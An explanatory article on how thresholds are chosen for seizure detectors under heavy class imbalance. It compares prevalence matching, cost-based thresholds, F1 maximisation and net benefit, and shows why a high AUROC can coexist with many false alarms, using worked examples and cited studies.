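# Prevalence-matched thresholds for imbalanced clinical classifiers and the false alarms of seizure detectors

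## Seizure alarms, rare events and the measures of error

A seizure detector is a program that analyses a recording from a patient, most often of the brain's electrical activity, and raises an alarm when the recording looks like a seizure. It scores each short stretch of the recording, and the alarm goes off when a score reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more seizures but causes more false alarms. Because seizures take up a very small part of most recordings, even a detector that seldom mistakes ordinary brain activity for a seizure can raise more false alarms than true ones. Prevalence matching is one rule for setting the threshold, in which the detector flags as much of the recording as truly contains seizure.

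### Seizures and the people who watch for them

A seizure is a period of abnormal, synchronised activity in one or more populations of brain cells. Moutonnet, White and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography*, report that a seizure usually lasts under two minutes and that symptoms range from strange sensations to convulsions. Most seizures stop by themselves. If one lasts more than five minutes, or several occur without recovery in between, doctors call it status epilepticus and treat it as an emergency.

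Unlike convulsions, many seizures have few or no visible signs and can be detected only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes. Most seizures in intensive care are of this kind, according to *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* (Bitar, Khan and Rosenthal, 2024). The patient may seem only confused, or may already be in a coma. *Continuous Versus Routine EEG in Critically Ill Patients Without Primary Neurologic Condition* describes such seizures as clinically indistinguishable from encephalopathy, the general brain dysfunction that comes with severe illness. The specialist reading the EEG looks for abnormal discharges that repeat more than 2.5 times a second for at least ten seconds, or for a pattern that lasts at least ten seconds and clearly evolves in frequency, shape or location. In critically ill newborns, 40%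 to 60% of seizures are visible only on EEG, according to *Neonatal Seizures*.

Definitions differ on whether these silent events count as seizures. The International League Against Epilepsy, the field's professional body, currently classifies only seizures with clinical features, which excludes events that appear on EEG alone (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025, *Updated classification of epileptic seizures*). For newborns, however, the League's task force defined a seizure as an event on the EEG, according to *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*. The amount of seizure activity marked in a recording therefore depends partly on the annotator's definition, which affects any rule that uses that amount as its target.

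Who watches for seizures depends on the setting. In intensive care the EEG may run for days, but few people can interpret it, and Moutonnet and colleagues report that hospitals ration monitoring for that reason. *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes* (Saab, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians and trainees at Stanford's hospitals mark suspicious stretches before a certified specialist makes the diagnosis. Diagnosis can come late. Bitar and colleagues cite a group of 23 patients who came through an emergency department with nonconvulsive status epilepticus, ten of whom had spent more than 24 hours in hospital before anyone diagnosed it.

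Epilepsy monitoring units admit people for several days of combined video and EEG recording. Staff want to reach the patient during a seizure to test speech, memory and movement, but *Automatic Computer-Based Detection of Epileptic Seizures* notes that they often cannot because the units are short of staff. *The Frequency of Clinical Seizures in Paroxysmal Events* describes a newborn unit where nurses and doctors press a button when they see a suspicious movement, but are not trained to read the EEG running beside the cot.

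At home nobody reads an EEG, and at night the family is asleep. *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting* (Kerr, McFarlane and Figueiredo Pucci, 2024) reviews the devices people use instead, which include sensors under the mattress and bands on the upper arm or wrist that measure signals such as movement and heart rate. These devices mostly detect convulsive seizures. This is a limitation, but the seizures they detect include the most dangerous kind, tonic-clonic seizures (stiffening of the body, then rhythmic jerking), which are the major risk factor for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

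### From recording to alarm

In *Automated Detection of Epileptic Seizures from EEG*, Kartali, Machidon and colleagues (2026) built a simple detector. It cuts the recording into one-second windows, and a small neural network gives each window a score between 0 and 1. The program then averages the scores over ten successive windows to smooth out isolated spikes, and flags every point where the average passes the threshold. It merges consecutive flags into one event, discards events shorter than ten seconds, and joins those less than 90 seconds apart. The resulting events are the alarms.

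Other detectors use different windows and rules. Saab and colleagues score one-minute windows. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) accepts a detection only when at least eight out of ten consecutive windows are positive. Grouping rules like this remove false alarms while missing few real seizures, because a seizure usually lasts longer than a single short window and a stray high score usually doesn't. They also mean that the number of wrong windows can differ from the number of false alarms, since twenty wrong minutes in a row may disturb a nurse only once instead of the twenty times they would if scattered through the night.

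A threshold of 0.5 is often not the right one for a seizure detector, even though the detector's score looks like a probability. Kartali and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each patient and ended up with values from 0.4 to 0.9. They could do this because experts had already annotated those patients' seizures, but such annotations are not available for a patient who has just been admitted.

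### One day of 1,440 windows

Take a day of recording cut into one-minute windows. There are 1,440 of them, and suppose that 14 contain seizure. An invented detector, at some threshold, produces these counts:

| | Seizure in window | No seizure in window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the window | 12 true positives | 28 false positives | 40 |
| Detector does not flag it | 2 false negatives | 1,398 true negatives | 1,400 |
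| Total | 14 | 1,426 | 1,440 |

All the basic measures are ratios of numbers in this table.

- Prevalence (π), or the true class balance, is the share of windows that truly contain seizure: 14/1,440, just under 1%.
- The predicted positive rate (r) is the share of windows that the detector flags: 40/1,440, or 2.8%.
- The true-positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of seizure windows that the detector flags: 12/14, or 86%.
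- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-seizure windows that it flags: 28/1,426, or 2.0%. Many medical papers give the complement instead, here 98.0%, under the name of specificity.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged windows that truly contain seizure: 12/40, or 30%.

The TPR and FPR together make up the operating point, and a different threshold gives a different one.

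The list omits accuracy, the share of all windows that the detector gets right, because accuracy can be higher for a useless detector than for a working one. The detector here gets 1,410 of 1,440 windows right, or 97.9%. One that never fires would miss every seizure but get the other 1,426 windows right, or 99.0%. Kerr and colleagues make the same point with ten minutes of seizure in the day, when a detector that never fires is 99.3% accurate.

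An FPR of 2% is small, but it applies to 1,426 windows while the TPR applies to 14, so the false positives outnumber the true ones by more than two to one. Precision, unlike the TPR and FPR, depends on the proportion of windows that contain seizures. If the same detector, with the same TPR and FPR, ran on a patient with 140 seizure minutes in the day, it would flag about 120 of them and about 26 other windows, and precision would rise from 30% to about 82%. On a day without any seizure, it would flag about 28 windows, all of them wrongly. For this reason, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, recommend that developers report sensitivity and specificity together with the predictive values, and they observe that studies of EEG detectors rarely do.

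Two further measures do not require choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen seizure window scores above a randomly chosen non-seizure window, with ties counting half. The day in the table has 14 × 1,426 = 19,964 such pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction that the detector ranks correctly, again counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Random scores give an AUPRC near the prevalence, which is about 0.01 on this day, so a value that looks poor beside an AUROC may be a large improvement on chance.

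Kljajic and colleagues found that researchers on newborn seizure detection report AUROC more than any other measure, and often report it alone. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common advice to switch to AUPRC when positives are rare. It shows that AUPRC is not generally better for comparing models under imbalance, and that it can unduly favour improvements in groups of patients where positives are more frequent. Both measures also summarise performance across every threshold, while a bedside device runs at a single one, which is the more immediate problem for a ward.

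### How rare seizures are in real recordings

The day in the table is hypothetical, but its proportions are typical. Kljajic and colleagues cite a newborn dataset of more than 50,000 channel-hours with about 50 times as much non-seizure as seizure data. In the Stanford training data, only 0.6% of the one-minute windows were marked as containing the start of a seizure. That figure understates the time spent in seizure because it excludes the later minutes of long seizures and because the technicians did not mark every seizure, but the order of magnitude is clear enough.

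The imbalance arises because seizures are short and patients spend most of their time without one. Kerr and colleagues write that critically ill patients with seizures often have fewer than two in 24 hours, each lasting two to five minutes. Many monitored patients have none. *Characterisation of neonatal seizures and their treatment using continuous EEG monitoring* (Rennie, de Vries and colleagues, 2018) followed 214 newborns in six European intensive care units, all monitored by EEG because of some clinical concern, and found seizures in 75. Those 75 had a median of only 68.5 minutes of seizure, while monitoring in the study typically lasted about 70 hours.

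Events are even rarer outside hospital. *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* reports results for a detector of tonic-clonic seizures on about 110 days of recordings. The detector caught 12 of the 18 seizures and raised roughly 34 false alarms. That is only about one false alarm every three days, but just 26% or so of the alarms were real. The sensitivity estimate is also imprecise because there were so few seizures. Catching 12 out of 18 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 84%.

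### What the two errors cost

When a seizure is missed, nobody treats it. Bitar and colleagues write that convulsive status epilepticus is likely to cause lasting damage to neurons after more than 30 minutes, and that up to 20% of patients with the generalised form die. They put the danger point for the nonconvulsive form at around an hour, but call that figure speculative. In newborns, untreated seizures may provoke further ones and add to an existing brain injury. At home, a missed convulsion can leave a person alone when they most need help.

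It is less certain how much of this harm faster detection would prevent. Bitar and colleagues describe a randomised trial that compared continuous EEG with short routine recordings in critically ill patients. Doctors adjusted medication more often in the continuous group, but mortality at six months did not differ.

*Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol* points out that a false alarm makes somebody stop what they are doing, look at the EEG and check on the patient. At home, somebody has to get out of bed. If the person who responds believes the alarm, they may give the patient drugs that can cause harm. Rennie and colleagues list the risks of overtreating a newborn as neurotoxic medication, a longer stay in intensive care and more time away from the parents. In their study, 27 babies without any seizure on EEG received antiseizure drugs during monitoring, while 14 babies who did have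 seizures received none. Clinicians made those errors without an automated alarm, so the numbers don't measure the effect of detectors, but they do show that both mistakes already happen on well-equipped wards.

Repeated false alarms also make people less responsive to true ones. Saab and colleagues give this effect, known as alarm fatigue, as a reason why clinicians don't use commercial detectors. The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how often real seizures occur. Kerr and colleagues call two false alarms a day intolerable for a person who has one seizure every three months. At that rate, the device would raise about 180 false alarms for each seizure.

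### Where to put the threshold

Unless the scores separate seizure from non-seizure windows perfectly, every threshold produces misses, false alarms or both. A hospital could fix a required sensitivity and accept the resulting false alarms, or limit false alarms and accept the resulting misses. It could also try to assign a weight to each kind of error and minimise the weighted total. To calculate false-positive rates for their Stanford detector, Saab and colleagues instead chose the threshold at which the class balance of the predictions matched the true class balance, which sets r equal to π in the notation above.

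On the day in the table, that means raising the threshold until the detector flags 14 windows instead of 40. This would remove some of the 28 false positives and perhaps some of the 12 true positives, since the rule determines only the number of windows flagged. Applying the rule exactly requires the prevalence, which is known only after an expert has annotated the recording. The rule also doesn't account for the consequences of a missed seizure or a false alarm.

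## Theory: what a prevalence-matched threshold does to true and false positives

On an annotated recording, a prevalence-matched threshold flags as many windows as truly contain seizure, taking those with the highest detector scores. On the day of 1,440 windows with 14 in seizure, the threshold is the fourteenth-highest score. If several windows tie at that score, the number flagged may be slightly too high or too low.

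### Equal numbers of misses and false positives

If 8 of the 14 flagged windows contain seizure, the other 6 are false positives. The day has 14 seizure windows, so the detector also missed 6. At a matched threshold, the numbers of false positives and false negatives are equal for any detector and any recording, because each false positive takes the place of a seizure window among those flagged.

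Precision and recall are therefore the same fraction, here 8/14 or 57%, and so is their harmonic mean, the F1 score. Reporting all three at a matched threshold gives no more information than reporting one. People who work on search engines and text classification call this the precision-recall break-even point, and *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions* (2014) defines it as the threshold that predicts as many positives as there actually are. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (Powers, 2015) adds that several measures that correct for chance, including Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation, also agree with one another at this point.

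The same result in rates begins with an identity that holds at every threshold. The flagged share of the recording consists of flagged seizure windows and flagged non-seizure windows:

r = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

Setting r equal to π and solving for the false-positive rate gives

FPR = π(1 − TPR)/(1 − π)

At a matched threshold, the FPR is zero if the detector catches every seizure window and reaches its maximum, π/(1 − π), if it catches none. At 1% prevalence, that maximum is 1.01% for any detector.

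The ceiling on the FPR can be used to check published figures. In the evaluation set that Saab and colleagues used at Stanford, 1,244 of 37,588 one-minute clips contained seizures, so the ceiling is 3.4%. They report an overall FPR of 8% for their first model and 2% for their improved one. If the matching and the FPR both refer to that whole set, 2% is possible under the rule they describe, but 8% is not.

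A low FPR at a matched threshold is weak evidence that a detector works. A detector that assigned random scores would flag 14 of the 1,440 windows, with an FPR of about 1%, and would catch about 1% of the seizure windows.

### The rule as a line on the ROC plot

The formula for the FPR can be rearranged as

TPR = 1 − FPR·(1 − π)/π

This is a straight line on the ROC plot. It starts in the top left corner, where detection is perfect, and falls to the horizontal axis at an FPR of π/(1 − π). The matched operating point is where the detector's ROC curve crosses the line. Since the curve rises from left to right while the line falls, they cross only once.

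With as many seizure as non-seizure windows, the line runs diagonally down to the bottom right corner. It steepens as seizures become rarer. Along the line, each percentage-point rise in FPR lowers TPR by 9 points at 10% prevalence and by 99 points at 1%. At 0.1%, the slope is −999, and the line is hard to tell from the left-hand edge of an ordinary plot.

The ROC curve does not change as long as the score distributions within seizure windows and within non-seizure windows stay the same. So when seizures become rarer, the crossing point moves along the curve towards the bottom left, and both the TPR and the FPR fall. Powers draws the same graph with counts on the axes instead of rates. The line then always runs at 45 degrees, because each extra false positive replaces one true positive.

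### A worked example with an AUROC of 0.95

How far the TPR falls depends on the shape of the ROC curve. Suppose the scores of seizure and non-seizure windows follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, but seizure windows have a higher mean. An AUROC of 0.95 then puts the two means 2.33 standard deviations apart. Real scores seldom fit this model exactly, but it allows us to calculate the TPR and FPR at any threshold.

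The threshold t is the number of standard deviations above the mean non-seizure score. The FPR is the area above t under a standard normal curve, and the TPR is the area above t − 2.33. At 1% prevalence, matching requires the FPR to be (1 − TPR)/99. This holds at t = 2.52, where the FPR is 0.58% and the TPR is 42%. The table gives the results for three prevalences. The counts are long-run averages for a day of 1,440 one-minute windows, so they include fractions.

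| Prevalence | Seizure windows a day | Matched TPR | Matched FPR | True positives a day | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 144 | 69% | 3.4% | 100 | 44 |
| 1% | 14.4 | 42% | 0.58% | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 1.44 | 20% | 0.08% | 0.3 | 1.1 |

All three rows describe the same detector, with the same AUROC. With a matched threshold, it misses more than half of the seizure windows at 1% prevalence. At 0.1%, it produces only about one false-positive window a day, but it correctly flags a seizure window only about once every three and a half days.

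A hospital might consider that too many missed seizure windows and require a TPR of 90%. At 1% prevalence, this lowers the threshold to 1.04 and raises the FPR to 14.8%. The detector would flag 13 seizure windows a day and about 211 others, roughly one false positive every seven minutes, and precision would be just under 6%. Compared with the matched threshold, it would catch about 7 more seizure windows a day and produce about 203 more false positives, or 29 for each additional seizure window caught.

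Matching does not minimise the number of errors either. At 1% prevalence the matched detector makes 8.3 misses and 8.3 false alarms, or 16.6 errors in all, whereas a detector that never fired would make only 14.4 errors, all of them misses. The silent detector makes fewer errors whenever the matched TPR is below 50%. Nobody would prefer it in practice, because everyone considers a missed seizure worse than a false alarm. Deciding which threshold is better requires specifying how much worse a missed seizure is.

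### Thresholds from costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard way to do this. Suppose a detector gives a window a probability p of containing seizure. Staying silent has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p is at or above

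cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. It is 1/21, or 4.8%, if a miss is 20 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equally bad.

Prevalence does not appear in this formula because it is already included in p. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 5% of the windows with a score of 5% contain seizure. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) report in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the optimal threshold for a calibrated model is the relative cost of the two errors.

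Many detectors aren't calibrated. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that a model can rank every case correctly and still report a 10% risk for patients who have the event 40% of the time. A detector can also lose its calibration when it is used where seizures are rarer. Elkan corrects for this by rescaling the odds. If a detector trained on equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure windows gives a window a probability of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. On a ward where 1% of windows contain seizure, the odds become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

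Matching avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. This is an advantage for a model like the Stanford one. Saab and colleagues oversampled seizure clips during training, with a 25-to-1 weighting, so its raw scores will tend to overstate the probability of a seizure.

In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) consider a general family of rules that choose the share of cases to flag, and prove that the average loss under these rules falls linearly as AUROC rises. Prevalence matching is the version for equal costs. In their example, one model ranks cases better than another (an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67) but has less accurate probabilities. Its average loss is 0.33 when they set the threshold directly from the costs, and 0.19 when they set the flagged share instead. For the other model, the share-based rule does slightly worse, with a loss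 of 0.25 against 0.23. So there is a case for using ranks when the probabilities are poor, but it weakens as calibration improves.

### The exchange rate that matching implies

Matching doesn't require deciding how many false positives a true positive is worth, but every threshold is the right one for some such ratio, which can be calculated. In the example at 1% prevalence, a score just below the matched threshold of 2.52 is 23.6 times as likely in a seizure window as in a non-seizure window. But non-seizure windows are 99 times as common, so there are 99/23.6, or about 4.2, non-seizure windows at that score for each seizure window. Lowering the threshold slightly would add false positives and true positives in that proportion. The matched threshold is therefore right only if catching one more seizure window is worth about four false positives. If it is worth more, the threshold should be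 lower.

The same calculation gives about 2 false positives per miss at 10% prevalence and about 10 at 0.1%. These ratios result from the prevalence and the shape of the score distributions, not from a deliberate choice.

They also depend on how good the detector is. With an AUROC of 0.99 instead of 0.95, the matched threshold at 1% prevalence implies that a miss is as bad as about 2.6 false positives. A hospital that upgraded its software and kept matching the threshold to prevalence would unintentionally give a missed seizure window less than two-thirds of its previous weight, even though its patients and nurses were the same.

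For comparison, the threshold that gives a TPR of 90% implies an exchange rate of about 130. The figure of 29 above was an average over all the seizure windows gained as the threshold was lowered, and the last windows gained each add many more false positives than the first.

Powers calls the break-even point a useful heuristic when the two kinds of error have equal weight and similar variance. The example suggests some caution, because at 1% prevalence, raising the threshold from that point removes about four false positives for each true positive lost. Someone who weighed both errors equally would therefore raise the threshold until the detector flagged only about 4 windows a day, which would reduce total errors from 16.6 to 12.6.

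Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, a paper about events such as loan defaults, objects more generally to measures whose trade-off between errors shifts with prevalence. Nikolopoulos argues that F1 and similar scores push thresholds to useless extremes as events become rarer, and proposes measures in which an institution explicitly sets its tolerance for false positives. The same objection applies to prevalence matching, because its trade-off between errors also shifts with prevalence.

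But TPR can fall with prevalence even when the threshold is well chosen. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold by treating one miss as being as bad as 20 false positives. In the example, its TPR still falls from 93% at 10% prevalence to 68% at 1% and 30% at 0.1%, because each true positive comes with more false ones when seizures are rare. Nikolopoulos grants that this is optimal when the relative harm of misses and false positives is fixed. The argument for holding the operating point steady assumes that a miss becomes more harmful as events become rarer, roughly in inverse proportion to their prevalence. That may be true for a bank regulator, but it is hard to see why it would be true for seizures, since a seizure does the same harm to a patient however common seizures are on the ward. A stronger objection to matching is that its TPRs of 69%, 42% and 20% are all well below what this hospital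 would want.

### Net benefit

If the exchange rate is known, or at least a plausible range, net benefit puts both errors on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it with the net profit of an importer who buys in one currency and sells in another. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure, and the exchange rate converts one into the other:

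net benefit = (true positives − false positives × w) / number of cases

Here w is the odds at the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which someone would want to act. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each unnecessary biopsy therefore counts as a ninth of a cancer found. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The matched threshold at 1% prevalence implies almost the same preference about seizures, because a window at the threshold has a 19% chance of containing one.

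The next table applies the formula to the detector at 1% prevalence. It gives the net benefit for a whole day, in seizure windows, without dividing by 1,440, to keep the numbers readable.

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Net benefit if a miss is worth 4 false positives | If worth 20 | If worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to prevalence | 6.1 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
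| Cost-based, for a ratio of 20 | 9.8 | 45.8 | −1.6 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| TPR of 90% | 13.0 | 211 | −39.8 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three working thresholds is the best in one column. If a miss is as bad as four false positives, the matched threshold is clearly the best, and the other two are worse than switching the detector off. If a miss is as bad as 100, matching gives up almost half of the available benefit. Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit over the whole range of preferences that doctors might reasonably hold. They also argue that a model's predictions can't guide a decision if nobody can say what risk would justify acting. Matching avoids that judgment only by using the prevalence to set the risk.

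### The threshold that maximises F1

Many researchers choose the threshold with the highest F1 score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if the scores are calibrated, this threshold is half of the best achievable F1. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged windows plus the number of seizure windows. Flagging one more window, with probability s of containing seizure activity, adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1, so flagging should stop once s falls to half of F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 50%.

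In the example at 1% prevalence, the threshold that maximizes F1 gives almost the same result as the prevalence-matched one. With the F1-maximizing threshold, a probability of 21%, F1 is 0.423 and the detector flags about 13 windows a day. With matching, F1 is 0.422 and the detector flags 14.4 windows a day.

F1 at the break-even point is often close to its maximum in real data too. In *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, Sumpter (2026) tested two classifiers on each of two benchmark datasets. F1 at the break-even point was 0.01 below its maximum on census records (24% positive) and 0.04 below on mammogram regions (2.3% positive).

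The prevalence-matched threshold and the threshold that maximises F1 differ when the detector is bad. Lipton and colleagues show that if every window gets the same calibrated score, flagging every window maximises F1. A seizure detector that learned nothing would then flag all 1,440 windows a day. Matching would flag 14 of them at random, which is also useless but produces far fewer false alarms. Lipton and colleagues encountered this problem when assigning subject labels to medical articles, where a model with no useful information about a rare label would apply it very often.

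F1 and matching pick such similar thresholds in ordinary cases that the criticism about costs also applies to F1. *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014) objects that the break-even point gives precision and recall the same importance for no particular reason. One could just as well choose the threshold where recall is twice the precision, and for some purposes that would be better.

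Sumpter raises a different objection, that matching the sizes of two groups is only a convention, and proposes matching their scores instead. This means lowering the threshold until a randomly chosen flagged case and a randomly chosen true case are equally likely to have the higher score. The method always flags more cases than there are positives, so recall is higher than precision. With the better mammogram classifier, it flagged 194 regions when 130 were truly positive, and it found 72% of the positives with a precision of 49%. At the break-even point, recall and precision were both 65%. Sumpter's threshold favours recall, as most people would want for seizures, but how strongly it does so depends on how the false positives rank, so it too sets a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms that nobody has chosen.

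### A cut-off equal to the prevalence

A similar-sounding rule with very different results sets the probability cut-off itself equal to the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, the detector then flags every window with at least a 1% chance of seizure. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) uses this rule with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. On a chess-endgame dataset with prevalences from 5% to 50%, the cut-off that gave the highest balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) stayed close to the prevalence.

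If a window's probability equals the prevalence, its score is equally likely in seizure and non-seizure windows. The rule therefore flags every window whose score is even slightly more likely in seizure windows. In the worked example, this puts the threshold halfway between the two means, with a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 12%. At 1% prevalence, the detector would flag about 187 windows a day, of which about 174 would be false positives, compared with 8 false positives under matching. By Elkan's formula, a cut-off of 1% is correct if a miss is as bad as 99 false positives.

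So a paper that says only that it "set the threshold to the prevalence" could mean either rule, and the number of false positives on the same detector could differ by a factor of about 20. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) uses a similar phrase, "prevalence threshold", for the prevalence below which a test's precision starts to drop steeply. This value describes a test whose operating point is already fixed, and it does not determine where to put the decision threshold.

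### Where matching is useful

Doctors often want to know the seizure burden, which is the share of a recording that is seizure. *From prehospital care to the emergency department* describes rapid EEG systems that raise an alert when the estimated burden passes a preset level such as 10%. If a detector's false positives and misses are equal in number, they cancel in the total, and the estimated burden is correct for the recordings used to set the threshold. In the worked example, a detector with a TPR of 90% would estimate a burden of nearly 16% when the true burden was 1%.

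This works for the group as a whole but not for each patient in it. Suppose the threshold matched at 1% is applied to individuals, and the TPR and FPR are the same for everyone. A patient with no seizures would have an estimated burden of about 0.6%, and one who was in seizure 10% of the time would have an estimate of 4.7%. If an alert was set to go off at an estimate of 10%, the true burden would have to reach about 23% to trigger it. When the TPR and FPR are known, one can correct the estimates by taking the identity given earlier for r and solving it for the patient's own π. Without that correction, the estimate is too low for patients with high burdens, who matter most.

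Matching also allows a fair comparison of two models on the same recordings, because both flag the same number of windows. The one with more true positives must have fewer false positives, so it is better however missed seizures are weighed against false alarms. Flores and colleagues prove more generally that when the number of flagged cases is fixed, net benefit, precision and recall all rank models in the same order. The ranking holds only for that number. If two ROC curves cross, the model that is better with 14 flagged windows a day may be worse with 200.

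### What matching leaves out

A bedside alarm can't use the procedure as described, because a day's windows can't be ranked until the day is over. The hospital has to set a cut-off from old recordings and keep it fixed. In the worked example, a cut-off matched at 1% prevalence would produce about 8 false-positive windows on a day with no seizures. Ranking that day's windows afterwards and flagging the top 1% would produce 14, because this rule flags 1% of windows whether or not any seizures occurred. Whether it flagged a given window would also depend on the other windows that day.

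Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that compete for a fixed quota, such as who gets one of the few intensive care beds, from those that people can make one at a time. Seizure alarms are mostly of the second kind, at least until staff run out of time to answer them. Matching imposes a quota anyway, set by prevalence rather than staffing. A unit that could check 40 flagged windows a day would get 14 at 1% prevalence. If sicker patients raised the prevalence to 10%, matching the threshold again would give the same number of nurses 144 windows to check.

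The rule also treats all seizure windows alike. A detector that flags only the last minute of a five-minute seizure gets the same credit as one that flags only the first, though the second gives a nurse four more minutes to respond. For false positives per 24 hours, which they offer as their measure of clinical usefulness, Saab and colleagues fixed the recall at 50%, 80% or 90% instead of matching the threshold to the prevalence. They counted a detection as correct only if it came within one or five minutes of the seizure's onset.

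## Theory: why a high AUROC can go with many false alarms

AUROC is the average of a detector's TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, with each FPR weighted equally. A ward can use only a small part of that range. In a day of 1,440 one-minute windows at 1% prevalence, an FPR of 2% already produces about 29 false-positive windows. FPRs below 2% have a fiftieth of the weight in the average, while half the weight goes to FPRs above 50%, where the detector flags more than 700 non-seizure windows a day.

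McDermott and colleagues express AUROC as one minus the average FPR when the threshold is placed at the score of each seizure window in turn. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore means that, on average, 5% of the non-seizure windows score above a seizure window. On this day, that is 71 windows.

AUROC does not depend on how many windows a monitor scores in a day. A blood test with an FPR of 3.6%, given once, gives a false positive for about 4 in 100 healthy people. A monitor with the same FPR that scores a window every minute produces 51 false positives per bed per day.

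Prevalence has no effect on AUROC either, as long as the score distributions within each class stay the same. It hardly changes the daily number of false positives, since nearly all windows are non-seizure, but it does change the number of false positives per true positive. With its threshold set to catch 70% of seizure windows, the detector from the worked example, which has an AUROC of 0.95, produces about 5 false positives per true positive at 1% prevalence and about 51 at 0.1%.

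### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

Call that detector A. Its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the seizure scores have a mean 2.33 standard deviations above the others. Detector B gives non-seizure windows the same scores as A does, but its seizure scores have twice the spread and a mean of 3.68. For normal scores, AUROC is the area under a standard normal curve below

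difference between the means / √(sum of the two variances)

This is 2.33/√2 for A and 3.68/√5 for B. Both equal 1.645, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.95. The table shows each detector's precision and number of false-positive windows per day at 1% prevalence.

| TPR | False positives a day, A | False positives a day, B | Precision, A | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 0.2 | 34% | 98% |
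| 70% | 51 | 6 | 16% | 62% |
| 90% | 211 | 189 | 6% | 6% |
| 95% | 353 | 497 | 4% | 3% |

At a TPR of 70%, A produces about eight times as many false positives as B. With a prevalence-matched threshold, A detects 42% of seizure windows and B detects 68%. Misses and false positives are equal in number at this threshold, so A has 8.3 of each per day and B has 4.6.

The AUROCs are equal because B's few very low seizure scores cancel the gain from its many high ones. Half of B's seizure scores are above 3.68, higher than nearly every non-seizure window. But about 3% are below the average non-seizure score, compared with 1% for A, and each of these ranks below more than 700 non-seizure windows.

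The two ROC curves cross at a TPR of 91%, where both detectors produce about 235 false positives a day. B is better at stricter thresholds, and A is better at looser ones. A ward that cannot respond to 235 false positives a day should therefore choose B, but the AUROC does not show this.

### What the average does measure

The theorem in which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues link AUROC to average loss is partly an answer to the statistician David Hand, who had questioned the use of AUROC for judging classifiers. Their operating condition, c, is the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. It is 0.5 if the two are equally bad and 0.95 if a miss is 19 times as bad. They suppose that nobody knows c when choosing a model, so all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Whoever later uses the model learns c and sets the predicted positive rate equal to it. The expected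 loss is then

π(1 − π)(1 − 2·AUROC) + 1/3

The proof works because moving the flagged share evenly from 0 to 1 is the same as placing the threshold at each window in turn. The expected FPR is 1 − AUROC when the threshold falls on a seizure window and one half, for any detector, when it falls on a non-seizure window. AUROC is therefore the only property of the detector that affects the average, so of two models tested on the same data, the one with the higher AUROC has the lower expected loss. This is a good reason to use AUROC when choosing a model without knowing where or how people will use it.

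Under this rule, a better ranking barely reduces the expected loss when seizure windows are rare. With equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure windows, the expected loss falls from 0.333 for random scores to 0.083 for a perfect ranking. It doesn't reach zero because the rule usually flags the wrong share of windows, however good the ranking. At 1% prevalence, the loss falls only from 0.333 to 0.323, a reduction of 3%. A detector that never fired would have a far lower expected loss of 0.01, since another theorem in the same paper shows that the expected loss of a fixed threshold equals its error rate.

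The losses are high because the rule ignores how rare seizures are. A hospital that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm has a c of 20/21, so the rule would flag 95% of the day's windows (1,371). For the same hospital, detector A's cost-based threshold flags about 56.

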